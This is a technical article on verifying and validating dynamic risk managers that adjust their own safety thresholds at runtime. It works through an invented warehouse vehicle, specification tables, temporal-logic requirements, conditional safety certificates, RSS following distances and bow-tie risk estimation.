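# Verifying and validating systems that adjust their own risk thresholds

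## What a dynamic risk manager does and what has to be shown about it

Dynamic risk management means estimating risk while a system is running and changing the system's limits or behaviour in response. An automated car does this when it lowers its top speed in fog. The component that does this is called the risk manager, and it has up to four parts. The risk estimator turns current observations into a probability or rate of harm. The risk threshold is the estimated risk above which the system must act. The response is what the system then does, such as slowing down or stopping. Some risk managers also have an update rule, which is a fixed procedure for changing the threshold during operation.

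The update rule causes most of the difficulty in verifying and validating a dynamic risk manager. Safety engineers have long experience approving machines with fixed limits. If a machine changes its own limits, the settings engineers tested in March may not be the ones it uses in June, so the March test report no longer proves much on its own.

Designers therefore confine the update rule to a permitted range, the set of threshold values and other settings that the system may choose from. They often add simpler components around the risk manager, such as a runtime monitor and a fallback. A runtime monitor is software that checks a running system against a stated property and reports violations. A fallback is a simpler behaviour, assured in advance, that the system switches to when the monitor triggers it.

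Verification shows that a component meets its specification, and validation shows that the specification and its assumptions fit the real use. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers call that setting the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed and approved to operate.

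### Risk, hazard and safety

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, and tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values.

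A safe system still carries some risk, and how much is tolerable is a social judgment that no estimator can compute. The risk threshold, by contrast, is an engineering setting, and somebody has to show that a system using it ends up within the tolerable level of risk.

The definition of a hazard is less settled. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in defining it as a system state that will lead to an accident when it coincides with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. Dynamic risk management, however, starts from the observation that the environment is usually not at its worst.

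### A warehouse vehicle

To illustrate the terms, we use an invented vehicle that carries goods through a warehouse where people also walk. It drives at up to 2 m/s, reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 2 m/s². At full speed it covers 1 m before the brakes act and another v²/2a = 4/4 = 1 m while braking, so it stops in 2 m and 1.5 s.

The vehicle's risk estimator gives the probability of contact with a person in the next 5 s. When the estimate exceeds a threshold of 0.002, the vehicle slows to a crawl. The risk manager may lower that threshold to as little as 0.001, which makes the vehicle more cautious, or raise it to as much as 0.005, which makes it less cautious. A separate guard, with no adjustable settings, brakes the vehicle to a stop whenever a person is within 5 m.

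An hour contains 720 windows of 5 s, so a vehicle whose true probability of contact was 0.002 in every window would touch somebody 1.44 times an hour on average. At 0.005, it would do so 3.6 times. No warehouse would accept either rate. The threshold makes sense only if the risk is far lower for most of the shift and slowing down prevents the contact. The estimator gives only the probability of contact, so the argument has to account for the severity of injury separately, through the vehicle's weight and its speed at impact.

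The vehicle still needs the risk manager as well as the guard. When the vehicle needs 2 m to stop, the guard can stop it with 3 m to spare if it detects a person standing still 5 m ahead. But if a person steps out from behind a rack 1 m ahead, the guard cannot stop the vehicle before it hits them. The vehicle therefore has to be moving slowly already when it reaches a blind corner, and in this design only the risk manager can slow it in advance.

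### What a worst-case limit costs

The traditional answer to the blind corner is a lower speed limit everywhere. If the vehicle must always be able to stop within 1 m, the speed limit v must satisfy 0.5v + v²/4 = 1, which gives about 1.24 m/s. A 100 m run then takes 81 s instead of 50 s, even at night when the building is empty.

Such losses motivate the approach. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, Weiss and Trapp (2019) argued that established static methods would require worst-case assumptions so strict that nobody could develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. In *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency*, Reich, Gerber and colleagues (2022) found that existing safety concepts for warehouses either keep robots and people apart altogether or stop the robot whenever its planned path overlaps a risk area drawn around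 a worker using worst-case assumptions.

Two projects with the manufacturer Hitachi give figures for how much time a risk manager could win back. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, predicted 20% less robot movement time in scenarios where people and robots move in similar directions. Fraunhofer IKS's *How robots in warehouses operate safely and efficiently* describes a simulation of automated forklifts at one blind corner. Sensors mounted in the building acted as a virtual traffic light, letting a forklift through at speed when nobody was near and slowing or stopping it otherwise. The researchers started virtual workers at various distances from the corner, so that some crossed ahead of the forklift and some behind it. Forklifts that could benefit from the sensors crossed in about 30% less time on average, and there were no collisions.

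Both figures are model predictions, and the virtual workers at the corner followed set paths. I would not apply either number to a real site without measuring it there, but the direction of the effect is easier to believe. Fraunhofer IKS also point out that relying on outside sensors introduces new hazards. A forklift that always takes the corner slowly does not need information about who is around it. If the forklift speeds up because a ceiling sensor has detected no one, a missed person can lead to an accident that the old speed limit would have prevented.

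*Taxonomy of Safe Uncertainty Handling in the Context of Dynamic Risk Management* (Schleiß, Zafar and colleagues, 2024) classifies schemes for handling uncertainty by utility (how useful the system remains) and assurability (how well anyone can establish that it is safe). It identifies precise and trustworthy estimates of uncertainty as a major factor in raising utility, so the performance gain is justified only to the extent that those estimates are sound.

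### The loop

Most designs share a structure from research on self-adaptive systems, which adjust themselves to changing conditions with little or no human help. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) describes a managed system, which does the work (here, driving and carrying), and a managing system, which monitors and adjusts it through a feedback loop. The loop monitors the system and its surroundings, analyses the situation and the options, plans the change, and executes it. Each step uses a shared store of models.

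*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) fits risk management into this loop by splitting the analysis in two and giving the planning step a safety task.

Monitoring collects information about the vehicle's surroundings, from its own sensors or from cameras in the building, and about the vehicle's state.

Dynamic risk assessment then estimates how dangerous the present situation is. It treats the vehicle as a black box and considers the consequences of its behaviour. The designer has to choose which features of the situation to observe, how to project them forward and on what assumptions, and how to rate the result. For the warehouse vehicle, the features might be the positions and walking directions of people nearby. The projection runs 5 s ahead, and the rating is the probability of contact. The model can be a Bayesian network, as *Enhancing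 Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes, or a bow-tie diagram, which links causes to a hazard and the hazard to its consequences, as in *ReSonAte* (2021).

Dynamic capability assessment evaluates what the system can safely do at the moment. Worn brakes, a dirty lens or a wet floor can each invalidate the 2 m stopping distance. One technique is the conditional safety certificate, which ties each safety guarantee to conditions that the system checks during operation.

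Dynamic risk control is the planning step. It uses both assessments to choose settings that keep the system safe while maximizing performance. The execution step then applies those settings by slowing the vehicle or moving the threshold.

The capability assessment and the risk assessment can overlap. When a camera gives uncertain results, for example, the capability assessment can rate the vehicle's perception as poor, and the risk assessment can raise the estimated risk. Schneider and colleagues note this overlap and say that designers must partition it carefully. If both assessments make the correction, the vehicle becomes needlessly slow. It is worse if neither does because each team assumes the other's assessment has made it.

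Schneider and colleagues describe the risk manager as a layer that supplements a system's existing safety functions by adjusting parameters engineers would otherwise fix during development. Their example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated cars that includes a safe lateral distance between vehicles. Human drivers break these rules quite often, so a car that applies them with fixed parameters may brake or swerve more cautiously than other drivers expect, which is not obviously safer. A risk manager could adapt the parameters to the situation.

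They also concede that parts of the risk manager may not meet the rigour that safety standards require of protective software, particularly where AI models assess the risk. They propose a conventional "last layer of defense" that is responsible for safety and that the outer layers, ideally, almost never trigger. The 5 m guard is such a layer, but it covers none of the dangerous situations at the blind corner. The more dangerous situations the last layer covers, the less has to be shown about the risk manager.

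Research on self-adaptation is extensive but offers limited help here. According to Mahdavi Hezavehi, most approaches choose between possible changes by their expected benefit, some also consider the cost of making the change, and few consider risk.

### Four grades of change

People use "adaptive" for anything from a speed that varies with traffic to a neural network that retrains itself. For assurance, it is useful to ask what stays constant, because engineers can only collect lasting evidence about things that remain after the system changes. Engineers could build the warehouse vehicle to any of four grades.

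| Grade of change | On the warehouse vehicle | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, changing estimate | The threshold stays at 0.002 and the estimate rises and falls with the traffic | The estimator, the threshold and the response |
| Choice among approved thresholds | The vehicle switches between 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005 according to the shift | The list, the conditions attached to each entry and the selection logic |
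| Threshold moved by a fixed update rule | The threshold slides between 0.001 and 0.005 after near misses or quiet hours | The update rule and the ends of the range |
| Revision of the rules or of a learned model | New site data retrain the risk estimator | The test that a revision must pass, and the limits it cannot touch, such as the 5 m guard |

If the risk threshold is fixed, the vehicle's design stays the same even as its behaviour varies, so every hour of testing is evidence about the exact configuration that will run.

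If a system chooses among several approved thresholds, the designer must repeat the work for each one and establish where it is safe. Diemert and Weber's classification of adaptations, the closest published one to these grades, distinguishes two cases. Under static assurance, every option is safe throughout the operational design domain. The designer must show this for each option, and must also show that the system selects only from the list and that the switch itself is safe. Under constrained assurance, an option is safe only while certain conditions hold, and the system must establish during operation that they do.

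Their illustration is a water heater with ten approved controller settings. It is hazardous for the outflow to stay above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds. One aggressive setting is safe only with fast-flowing water colder than 2 °C, so the heater measures its water supply for an extended period before switching to that setting. In the warehouse, 0.005 might be acceptable only on a night shift with no pickers on foot. The vehicle's safety then depends on reliable information about who is in the building.

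For constrained assurance, Diemert and Weber require each adaptation to tighten the conditions of operation. This requirement suits thresholds poorly, because a vehicle that adopted the night setting could not go back to the day setting in the morning. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) uses the same four types and attributes this requirement to the earlier work.

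An update rule replaces the list with a continuous range of values. This need not weaken assurance, since Diemert and Weber allow a set of approved options to be infinite if someone shows in advance that every member is safe. But the designer must also examine the sequence of values, because it could be unsafe even though each value might pass inspection on its own. Under a rule that raises the threshold after quiet hours and lowers it after near misses, the threshold could swing back and forth, or creep up to 0.005 and stay there because the near misses went unrecorded.

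If a system can revise its rules or model, nobody can check all its options beforehand. Diemert and Weber call this dynamic assurance, and in their example the heater has a neural network that it can rewrite. A candidate network must pass a suite of simulations before it takes over. The heater then tracks how long the outflow stays within 5% of the 90 °C limit, and resets the controller if the total exceeds, say, 60 seconds in an hour. The evidence gathered before release covers the simulations and the reset. Nobody has evidence about the next network until it exists, and even then the simulations may have missed something. Diemert and Weber include that possibility in their definition of dynamic assurance.

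Machine learning does not by itself put a system in this last grade. If a learned component only chooses among options that are safe in every situation, a bad choice can waste time but cannot make the system unsafe. This no longer holds when the options are safe only under certain conditions, because a bad choice is then a hazard.

Diemert and Weber have one further type, non-interference, for adaptations that do not affect safety-critical functions. Even a drastic adaptation can qualify if an independent safety monitor handles the hazard unaided and the adaptation cannot disturb the monitor. Diemert and Weber admit that a real heater would probably just have an independent cut-off. They have tested the scheme only on the heater so far, which they say is not enough. The scheme is best taken as a checklist of what to argue. The warehouse vehicle would qualify for non-interference in open aisles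 where the guard detects everyone in time, but not at blind corners, so its designer has to assure the threshold changes directly.

### The claims

An assurance case for the vehicle needs five claims, and each can be false even if the other four are true. For example, even if the logic is flawless, the vehicle will drive past a person at full speed if the estimator estimates the risk at a tenth of its true value.

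1. The estimates are accurate. When the estimator gives a 0.002 probability of contact, the true frequency in such situations should be close to 2 in 1,000.
2. The logic is correct. The vehicle slows whenever the estimate exceeds the threshold in force, and the guard stops it for a person within 5 m whatever the risk manager has computed.
3. Every permitted change is safe. This covers all values from 0.001 to 0.005, the moves between them and, if the design allows revisions, whatever the acceptance test lets through.
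4. The assumptions hold in use. The 2 m stopping distance presumes a certain floor, load and state of the brakes. Runtime monitors can watch such conditions, but *CUBICS* (2026) points out that they typically report only whether a constraint is violated, without a figure for confidence in the probability of failure.
5. The evidence stays valid. Racks move, staff change and sensors age after the assessor has signed. One response is the dynamic safety case, an assurance case that engineers or the system itself update with data from operation; *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) traces the idea to Denney and colleagues. A vehicle that changes its own threshold adds a difficulty, since the accident-free hours it logged at 0.001 say little about how it will behave at 0.005.

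## Writing down what the system may change

Someone has to write down what the system may change before anyone can show that every permitted change is safe. The table gives a seven-step procedure for writing this down, with the entries for the warehouse vehicle.

| Step | What to write down | Warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The adjustable settings; everything else stays fixed | The risk threshold |
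| 2 | The joint range: which combinations of values the system may use | 0.001 to 0.005, with the top speed fixed at 2 m/s |
| 3 | The speed of change | The threshold may fall at once, but may rise to at most 0.0005 above its lowest value in the past hour |
| 4 | The inputs that may drive a change | Near-miss records, hours driven, sensor self-checks |
| 5 | The requirements that no change may touch | The 5 m guard, the brake settings and this specification |
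| 6 | The fallback and its triggers | Crawl at 0.3 m/s until a supervisor resets the vehicle; triggered by a monitor violation or a missing estimate |
| 7 | The log | Time, old and new value, the inputs behind the change, the estimate at that moment |

Some settings are easy to overlook in step 1 because they do not look like settings. If the vehicle carries a map of blind corners that the site can update, the map belongs on the list.

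Step 4 deliberately leaves out the delivery backlog. If a late lorry could raise the threshold, the vehicle would accept more risk on the days when the floor is most crowded. The self-checks are included because a broken camera records no near misses, which looks the same in the data as a quiet week.

Step 5 matters most when software proposes revisions to its own rules. The log in step 7 lets an assessor sort the vehicle's hours by the threshold in force. Some regulators let manufacturers file such a list as a plan for future changes.

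*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar document, the safe operating concept, which specifies safe operation given the operating context and known hazards. Its safety argument makes one claim for operation inside the defined context and another for operation outside it. The fallback supports the second claim, because a vehicle that strays onto the loading dock still needs a specified behaviour there.

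### Two ways to get the range wrong

The first error is to bound each setting but not the combination. Suppose the designer also lets the risk manager choose the vehicle's speed at blind corners, from 1.2 to 2 m/s, and how wide it swings around the end of the rack. A wide turn reveals a person 2 m ahead, and a tight turn only 1 m ahead. An engineer tests the wide turn at 2 m/s, and the vehicle stops in exactly 2 m. The engineer then tests the tight turn at 1.2 m/s, and the vehicle stops in 0.96 m. Both settings have now passed at both ends of their ranges.

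Yet the specification also permits 2 m/s with the tight turn. The vehicle then covers the whole 1 m during its 0.5 s reaction time, so it hits the person at full speed. The range should have been a formula over both settings, requiring that 0.5v + v²/4 not exceed the distance at which the vehicle first sees someone.

The second error is to bound the values but not how fast they change. Suppose the threshold is 0.001 and the risk estimate is 0.003, so the vehicle is moving slowly past a busy aisle. Because the last few hours were quiet, the update rule then raises the threshold to 0.005. Both thresholds are in range, but the vehicle accelerates to 2 m/s when nothing on the floor has changed. If a near miss then returns the threshold to 0.001, the vehicle brakes again.

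Limiting the size of each step does not fix this. If the rule may add 0.0005 per update and runs ten times a second, it can cross the whole range in 0.8 s. The limit has to apply to the change over a period of time, as in step 3, where the same climb takes at least seven hours.

### Three requirements as formulas

Signal temporal logic is a notation for timed conditions on measured signals. A program can check a recording or a running vehicle against these conditions without anyone having to interpret an English sentence. The main operator is "always", and always(1.5, 5) means that a condition must hold throughout the period from 1.5 to 5 s after the present moment. The arrow means "if the left side holds, the right side must hold".

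Let p be the estimated probability of contact, θ the threshold, v the speed in m/s, d the measured distance in metres to the nearest person, and m the lowest threshold of the past hour.

**Response:** always ( p > θ → always(1.5, 5) v ≤ 0.3 )

Whenever the estimate exceeds the threshold, the vehicle is at a crawl within 1.5 s and stays at a crawl until the end of the 5 s that the estimate covers. The deadline is feasible because slowing from 2 to 0.3 m/s takes 1.35 s, made up of 0.5 s of reaction and 0.85 s of braking.

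**Guard:** always ( d ≤ 5 → always(1.5, 2) v = 0 )

Whenever the vehicle measures a person within 5 m, it is stationary from 1.5 s to 2 s after that measurement. The threshold does not appear in this formula, so changing the threshold cannot weaken it.

**Adaptation:** always ( 0.001 ≤ θ ≤ 0.005 and θ ≤ m + 0.0005 )

The threshold stays in its range and never stands more than 0.0005 above its lowest value of the past hour.

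The notation also has an operator "eventually", meaning at some moment in the interval. If the response requirement used "eventually" instead of the inner "always", a vehicle that slowed to 0.3 m/s for an instant and then sped up again would comply. The formulas show not only whether a condition holds but also by how much. For example, if the threshold has risen by 0.0003, the rate condition holds with 0.0002 to spare.

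All three formulas use measured signals. If the sensor misses a person, d stays large and the guard formula holds even as the vehicle hits that person. Verifying the system against the formulas therefore does not show whether d matches the real distance. Checking that is part of validation.

### Permissions that depend on conditions

The table gives one range for all circumstances. Often a designer wants to permit more under certain conditions, which calls for a conditional safety certificate, or ConSert. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2015) explains the idea with a tractor and a round baler. The baler takes control of the tractor, steers it along the rows of cut crop, stops it when the bale is full and ejects the bale. Tractor, baler and sensors may come from different manufacturers, and nobody can analyse every combination beforehand. At the time, such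 systems worked only for fixed pairs that their makers had analysed together.

The ConSert method proceeds as follows.

1. The baler's manufacturer takes responsibility for the whole combination and analyses its hazards. One is that the tractor starts moving by itself while it should be standing still.
2. The manufacturer rates each hazard using the agricultural safety standard, ISO 25119. Near houses, where bystanders are present for 1–10% of operating time, this hazard requires performance level d. Elsewhere, at 0.1–1%, the less demanding level c is enough.
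3. The manufacturer defines three guarantees. The best permits full automation everywhere. The middle one permits it only in certain areas. The default permits very little, for instance no automatic steering and no acceleration from standstill, but the system can always grant it.
4. For each guarantee, the manufacturer writes a logical formula over two kinds of input. Demands are properties that other machines must guarantee, such as level d against self-acceleration. Runtime evidence is anything the system can check as true or false, such as its position on a map.
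5. An independent expert or authority checks the argument behind all the variants and issues the certificate before the machine is sold.
6. In the field, the machines that depend on no others evaluate their evidence first and pass their guarantees upward. The baling application at the top compares these with its demands and grants the best guarantee whose formula is true.

A tractor that offers only level c can therefore still bale automatically if the map shows no houses nearby. The positioning then becomes safety-critical too. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues acknowledge this and assume, for the example, that it can be made safe. The demands come from ordinary failure analysis. One failure listed for the baling case in *WP6*, material from the European research project EMC2, is a rear gate that opens when it must not, possibly because a third-party device sent an unwarranted request.

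Commercial machines now do a simpler version of the check. In *Round baler controls tractor* (2020), the manufacturer Krone announced the first round balers certified to control a tractor. AEF, an industry foundation for farm electronics, certified them. According to AEF's *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)*, each machine that passes a conformance test receives a digital certificate, and the tractor and implement check each other's certificates when first connected. This check confirms that both machines passed a test, while a ConSert adds conditions that the machines keep evaluating as they work.

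Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an introduction for practitioners, explains the mechanics in more detail using the example of a robot cell. The robot requires that nobody can reach it before it has stopped, and a laser scanner guarantees a minimum time before anyone can. That time is the spare depth of the scanned zone divided by a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. With 0.8 m to spare, the scanner could guarantee 0.5 s, which is enough for a robot that stops in 0.4 s but not for one that needs 0.7 s. The sample code handles faulty or missing readings cautiously by counting an unknown value as false.

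The monitor also takes a majority vote over recent readings, so that one stray reading does not withdraw a guarantee. This delays the response to a real change. With three readings at ten per second, the change takes effect one reading later, and the warehouse vehicle would travel a further 0.2 m at full speed. The stopping calculation has to include that distance.

ConSerts are easy to review. By Fraunhofer IESE's count, the generated monitor has about 150 lines of fixed code and ten more for each element. The monitor's output can change during operation, but its structure cannot. For the warehouse vehicle, a ConSert could permit thresholds up to 0.005 while ceiling sensors guarantee a view of the corner and the lens check passes, up to 0.002 while only the lens check passes, and 0.001 otherwise. Conditions can only be true or false. Schneider and colleagues suggest extending the logic to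 probabilities, which a condition such as "the corner is probably empty" would need.

### A safe distance with adjustable parameters

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, shows what a risk manager might adjust on a real road. Its minimum distance behind another car is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

Here v is the rear car's speed and w is the front car's. The formula describes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the rear car accelerates at a during its response time ρ and then brakes at no more than b.

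If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the distance is 62.6 m, a gap of more than three seconds. A fixed b has to suit a wet road, so the car also keeps this distance on a dry one. Other drivers move into the gap, and the car has to fall back again. If the car can establish that it will brake at 6 m/s², the distance drops to 40.6 m.

When a risk manager adjusts these parameters, the capability assessment covers the rear car's own braking, b, and the risk assessment covers what the front car is likely to do. Here too, the combination of changes needs a bound. If the risk manager relaxes b to 6 m/s² and also lowers B to 6 m/s², the distance falls to 32.3 m, about half the original. If the road turns out to be wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a gap of 40.6 m is 22 m too short.

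Even with better parameters, the formula would still have weaknesses. Schneider and colleagues note that physics-based criteria leave out what is known about how road users interact. For example, the formula has no term for a driver's expectation that the car ahead will brake when a ball rolls into the street.

### When caution causes the accident

A natural policy for all these settings is to tighten them automatically but relax them only when evidence supports it. This assumes that a tighter setting is safer, which is often true in a warehouse but sometimes isn't on a road.

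*Introducing ASIL inspired dynamic tactical safety decision framework for automated vehicles* (Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical counterexample. A car drives at 72 km/h, 40 m behind one vehicle and 20 m ahead of another. Its radar mistakes water spray for an obstacle, and the car brakes at 0.8 g. At that speed, 20 m is one second of travel, so a following driver who brakes equally hard must react within one second to avoid a collision.

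Their rules give this needless braking a rating of ASIL D, the strictest Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The level combines the severity of the harm, exposure to the situation and how well people can control it. In the example, the car can lower the rating to ASIL B by speeding up, until a collision with the vehicle in front becomes the new hazard. The ratings are illustrative rather than experimental, but they show that braking is not always the cautious choice.

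The remedy is to specify needless stops as a hazard too. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) does so by requiring the system to avoid unnecessary braking above comfort level in a given scenario, at whatever integrity level the analysis yields. For the warehouse vehicle, a similar analysis would cover loads that shift under braking and vehicles in convoy. Two such vehicles at 2 m/s need at least 1 m between them, because the second travels that far before its brakes act.

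So the policy must let the system tighten automatically only towards a setting that the designer has analysed for the harm it can cause as well as the harm it prevents. The policy also needs a practical way to relax the threshold. If every near miss lowers the threshold and only a rare committee meeting can raise it, it will end up at 0.001 permanently, and the staff will look for ways around it. The slow rise in step 3 provides a way to relax it, as long as the sensors were working during the quiet hours that the rise is based on.

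### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

How often a vehicle at threshold 0.005 will touch somebody is an empirical question. Whether that is too often is a social judgment.

Aviation separates acceptable risk from actual risk. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) expresses the maximum acceptable probability as a target level of safety, for example one sideways runway excursion per million taxi operations. The actual risk starts from an approved baseline and changes over the system's lifetime. Engineers can track the actual risk and compare it with the target, but they cannot determine from the tracking what the target should be.

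For automated driving, a 2022 EU regulation requires the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) treats these criteria as something for society to negotiate and leaves them outside its framework. Hawkins and colleagues also take them as an input. They say the criteria are hard to set because people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous machine than from a conventional one, and because the autonomous machine's new risks have to be weighed against its benefits. Fraunhofer IKS sees governments and authorities as representing society's expectations when they write standards. In practice, then, a manufacturer proposes a criterion and an authority judges it.

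The division is less clear inside the risk manager. SafeTRANS's *Künstliche Moral im dynamischen Risikomanagement*, the abstract of a German talk, describes how a system balances risks against benefits as part of its "artificial morality", which engineers must align with society's values. The warehouse update rule is a modest example, since raising the threshold after quiet hours allows some risk of contact in exchange for faster deliveries. The person accountable for safety at the site should therefore approve the limits of the range and the rate of increase, rather than leave them to whoever tunes the software.

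Specialists disagree about whether a system may go further and set its own safety integrity level at runtime. Khastgir and colleagues argue that it should, because a rating made during development is "frozen in time" and experts rate the same hazard differently. Their system would compute severity, exposure and controllability continuously from fixed rules. One rule for pedestrians raises the severity from the lowest class to the highest as the car and pedestrian move faster. They concede that the detector of hazardous events would have to meet ASIL D.

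By contrast, Fraunhofer IKS would keep any system that can adapt its own goals away from safety-related tasks in open environments. The safety researchers Menon and Alexander see an advantage in deciding during development, when people can work calmly and without extreme time pressure. The organisers of *Dynamic Risk Assessment in Autonomous Systems*, a session at the 2023 DATE conference, asked but did not answer whether it is reasonable for algorithms to determine integrity levels at runtime, since judging a risk acceptable is a moral decision.

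Much of the disagreement arises because an ASIL both rates a hazard and prescribes how rigorously engineers must develop its controls. Salem and colleagues observe that ISO 26262 merges the reduction of risk with the integrity of the function that achieves it, whereas its parent standard, IEC 61508, separates them. The rating can reasonably change with the situation, but the rigour of development cannot, because software that a team developed to level B does not become level D software when a child runs into the road.

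A runtime rating is therefore defensible for keeping the system out of situations that its components are not good enough for, but not for declaring the components good enough. ConSerts stay within this limit by selecting level c or d from a list that an expert has approved. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a similar approach, in which the supervisor identifies which of the situations analysed in advance the vehicle is in and applies the corresponding response.

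## Checking the risk estimates against what happens

The formulas in the specification use the estimated probability of contact without checking it, so somebody has to compare the estimates with outcomes. This is difficult because contacts are rare and a working risk manager prevents many of those that would have shown whether its estimates were right.

### From a bow-tie diagram to a probability

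*ReSonAte*, a framework that Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues developed at Vanderbilt University, estimates risk from a bow-tie diagram, in steps that an assessor can check by hand. The left of the diagram shows threats, which are ordinary events that can start an accident, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. The middle shows the top event, the point at which the system loses control of the hazard. For the simulated car in their study, this means approaching an obstruction at an unsafe speed. The right shows the consequence, a collision.

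The barriers are on the lines between the threat, the top event and the collision. A neural network that steers by camera should keep a threat from leading to the top event. Automatic emergency braking, which uses radar, should keep the top event from leading to a collision.

With two threats, the calculation is

collision rate = (T₁ × F₁ + T₂ × F₂) × F₃

T₁ and T₂ are the rates at which the threats occur, F₁ and F₂ are the probabilities that the barriers after them fail, and F₃ is the probability that the emergency braking fails. The diagram stays the same, but all of these numbers can depend on the current state, which consists of known faults, the environment and the outputs of monitors.

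Suppose the warehouse vehicle is approaching a busy corner at 2 m/s during a shift change. Pickers walk out of the aisle, and drivers step down from parked trucks. A camera-based planner normally detects them early and steers around them. The 5 m guard acts after the planner, and it fails in one case in five because some people appear too close for the vehicle to stop.

| | Clean lens | Dirty lens |
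|---|---|---|
| Pickers stepping out, per 5 s | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability that the planner misses a picker | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Drivers stepping down, per 5 s | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the planner misses a driver | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Top events, per 5 s | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Probability that the guard stops too late | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Contacts, per 5 s | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The dirty lens triples the estimate, which exceeds the threshold of 0.002, so the vehicle slows down. With the threshold at 0.005, it would drive on. The last row is strictly an expected number of contacts, but the probability of at least one contact is almost the same, at 1 − e^(−0.003), or 0.002996.

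The estimate describes what would happen if the vehicle continued at 2 m/s. It has to leave out any slowdown it may trigger. Otherwise the estimate would drop as soon as the vehicle planned to slow, and the vehicle would no longer have a reason to slow.

The failure probabilities come from trial counts through Laplace's rule of succession, which gives (k + 1)/(n + 2) for a barrier that failed k times in n trials. A barrier with no failures in 300 trials gets 1/302, or about 0.3%, rather than zero. For the pickers in the table, 2 misses in 298 staged encounters with a clean lens give 3/300 = 0.01, and 2 misses in 98 encounters with a dirty lens give 3/100 = 0.03.

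Two failures in 98 trials give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 0.25% to 7.2%. If only the figure for pickers changes, the final estimate for the dirty lens can lie anywhere between 0.0013 and 0.0055. At the low end the vehicle keeps going with a threshold of 0.002, and at the high end it slows down even with a threshold of 0.005. Hartsell and colleagues leave confidence bounds on their estimates to future work, but a risk manager that adjusts its own threshold needs them from the start.

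### The simulated collisions

To estimate how well the neural network avoids slow or stopped vehicles, the Vanderbilt team ran 300 simulated scenarios. Each contained that threat once and no other, while the weather and the camera faults varied. The network's success depends on seven readings: a blur alarm and an occlusion alarm for each of three cameras, and a score from a monitor that detects unfamiliar images. The six alarms alone have 64 possible combinations, so each would have fewer than five scenarios on average. The team therefore estimated the effect of each reading separately and combined the results.

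Their rule multiplies the success probabilities for the individual readings and divides by the overall success probability once for every reading after the first. This is correct only if the readings are independent, both overall and among the successes. A violation is sometimes obvious because the result is greater than 1. For example, if the barrier succeeds 90% of the time overall, and 99% of the time given either of two favourable readings, the rule gives 0.99 × 0.99/0.9 = 1.09. Anyone who uses the rule should run it on every combination of readings before release.

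To validate the estimates, Hartsell and colleagues tested the car in 46 scenes with varying cloud, rain and water on the road, and added glare, blurred images and blocked cameras. A few of these scenes were apparently also used to produce the estimates, so the test was not entirely independent. For six scenes of increasing difficulty, the team averaged 20 runs each and compared the estimated collision rate with the number of collisions. The two rose together, and the team describes the correlation as strong. Above one collision per minute, the estimates were somewhat too high.

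They also tested whether the changing estimate explains the collisions better than a constant rate does. The car averaged 0.829 collisions per minute over 608 simulated runs. The log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the observed data, was −740.7 for a constant rate of 0.829 and −709.8 for the changing estimate. The difference of 30.9 means that the observed collisions were about 26 trillion times as probable under the changing estimate, or about 5% more probable per run on average. The constant rate had an advantage in this comparison because the team calculated it from the same collisions.

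So the estimator can distinguish dangerous scenes from harmless ones. A correlation would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high, so it cannot show that the estimates are accurate. A line the team fitted to the runs with estimates up to 1.0 is better evidence, because its slope was close to one actual collision per estimated collision.

But a car that has 0.829 collisions per minute, or about 50 per hour, would not be released. Hartsell and colleagues note that harm in a finished product comes from rare combinations of conditions that random sampling seldom hits, and they suggest guided sampling, a form of rare-event simulation. They also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle. Its estimated likelihood of collision rose to 0.25 when a thruster degraded and fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed its thrust, but the team had not yet compared these figures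 with outcomes over many runs.

### When barriers fail together

Multiplying F₁ by F₃ is correct only if the guard is no more likely to fail when the planner has already failed. Hartsell and colleagues explicitly assume that no two barriers share a cause of failure. This is partly reasonable for their car, since one barrier uses cameras and the other uses radar. Heavy rain can degrade both, but the calculation allows for this to the extent that the state includes rain and camera faults.

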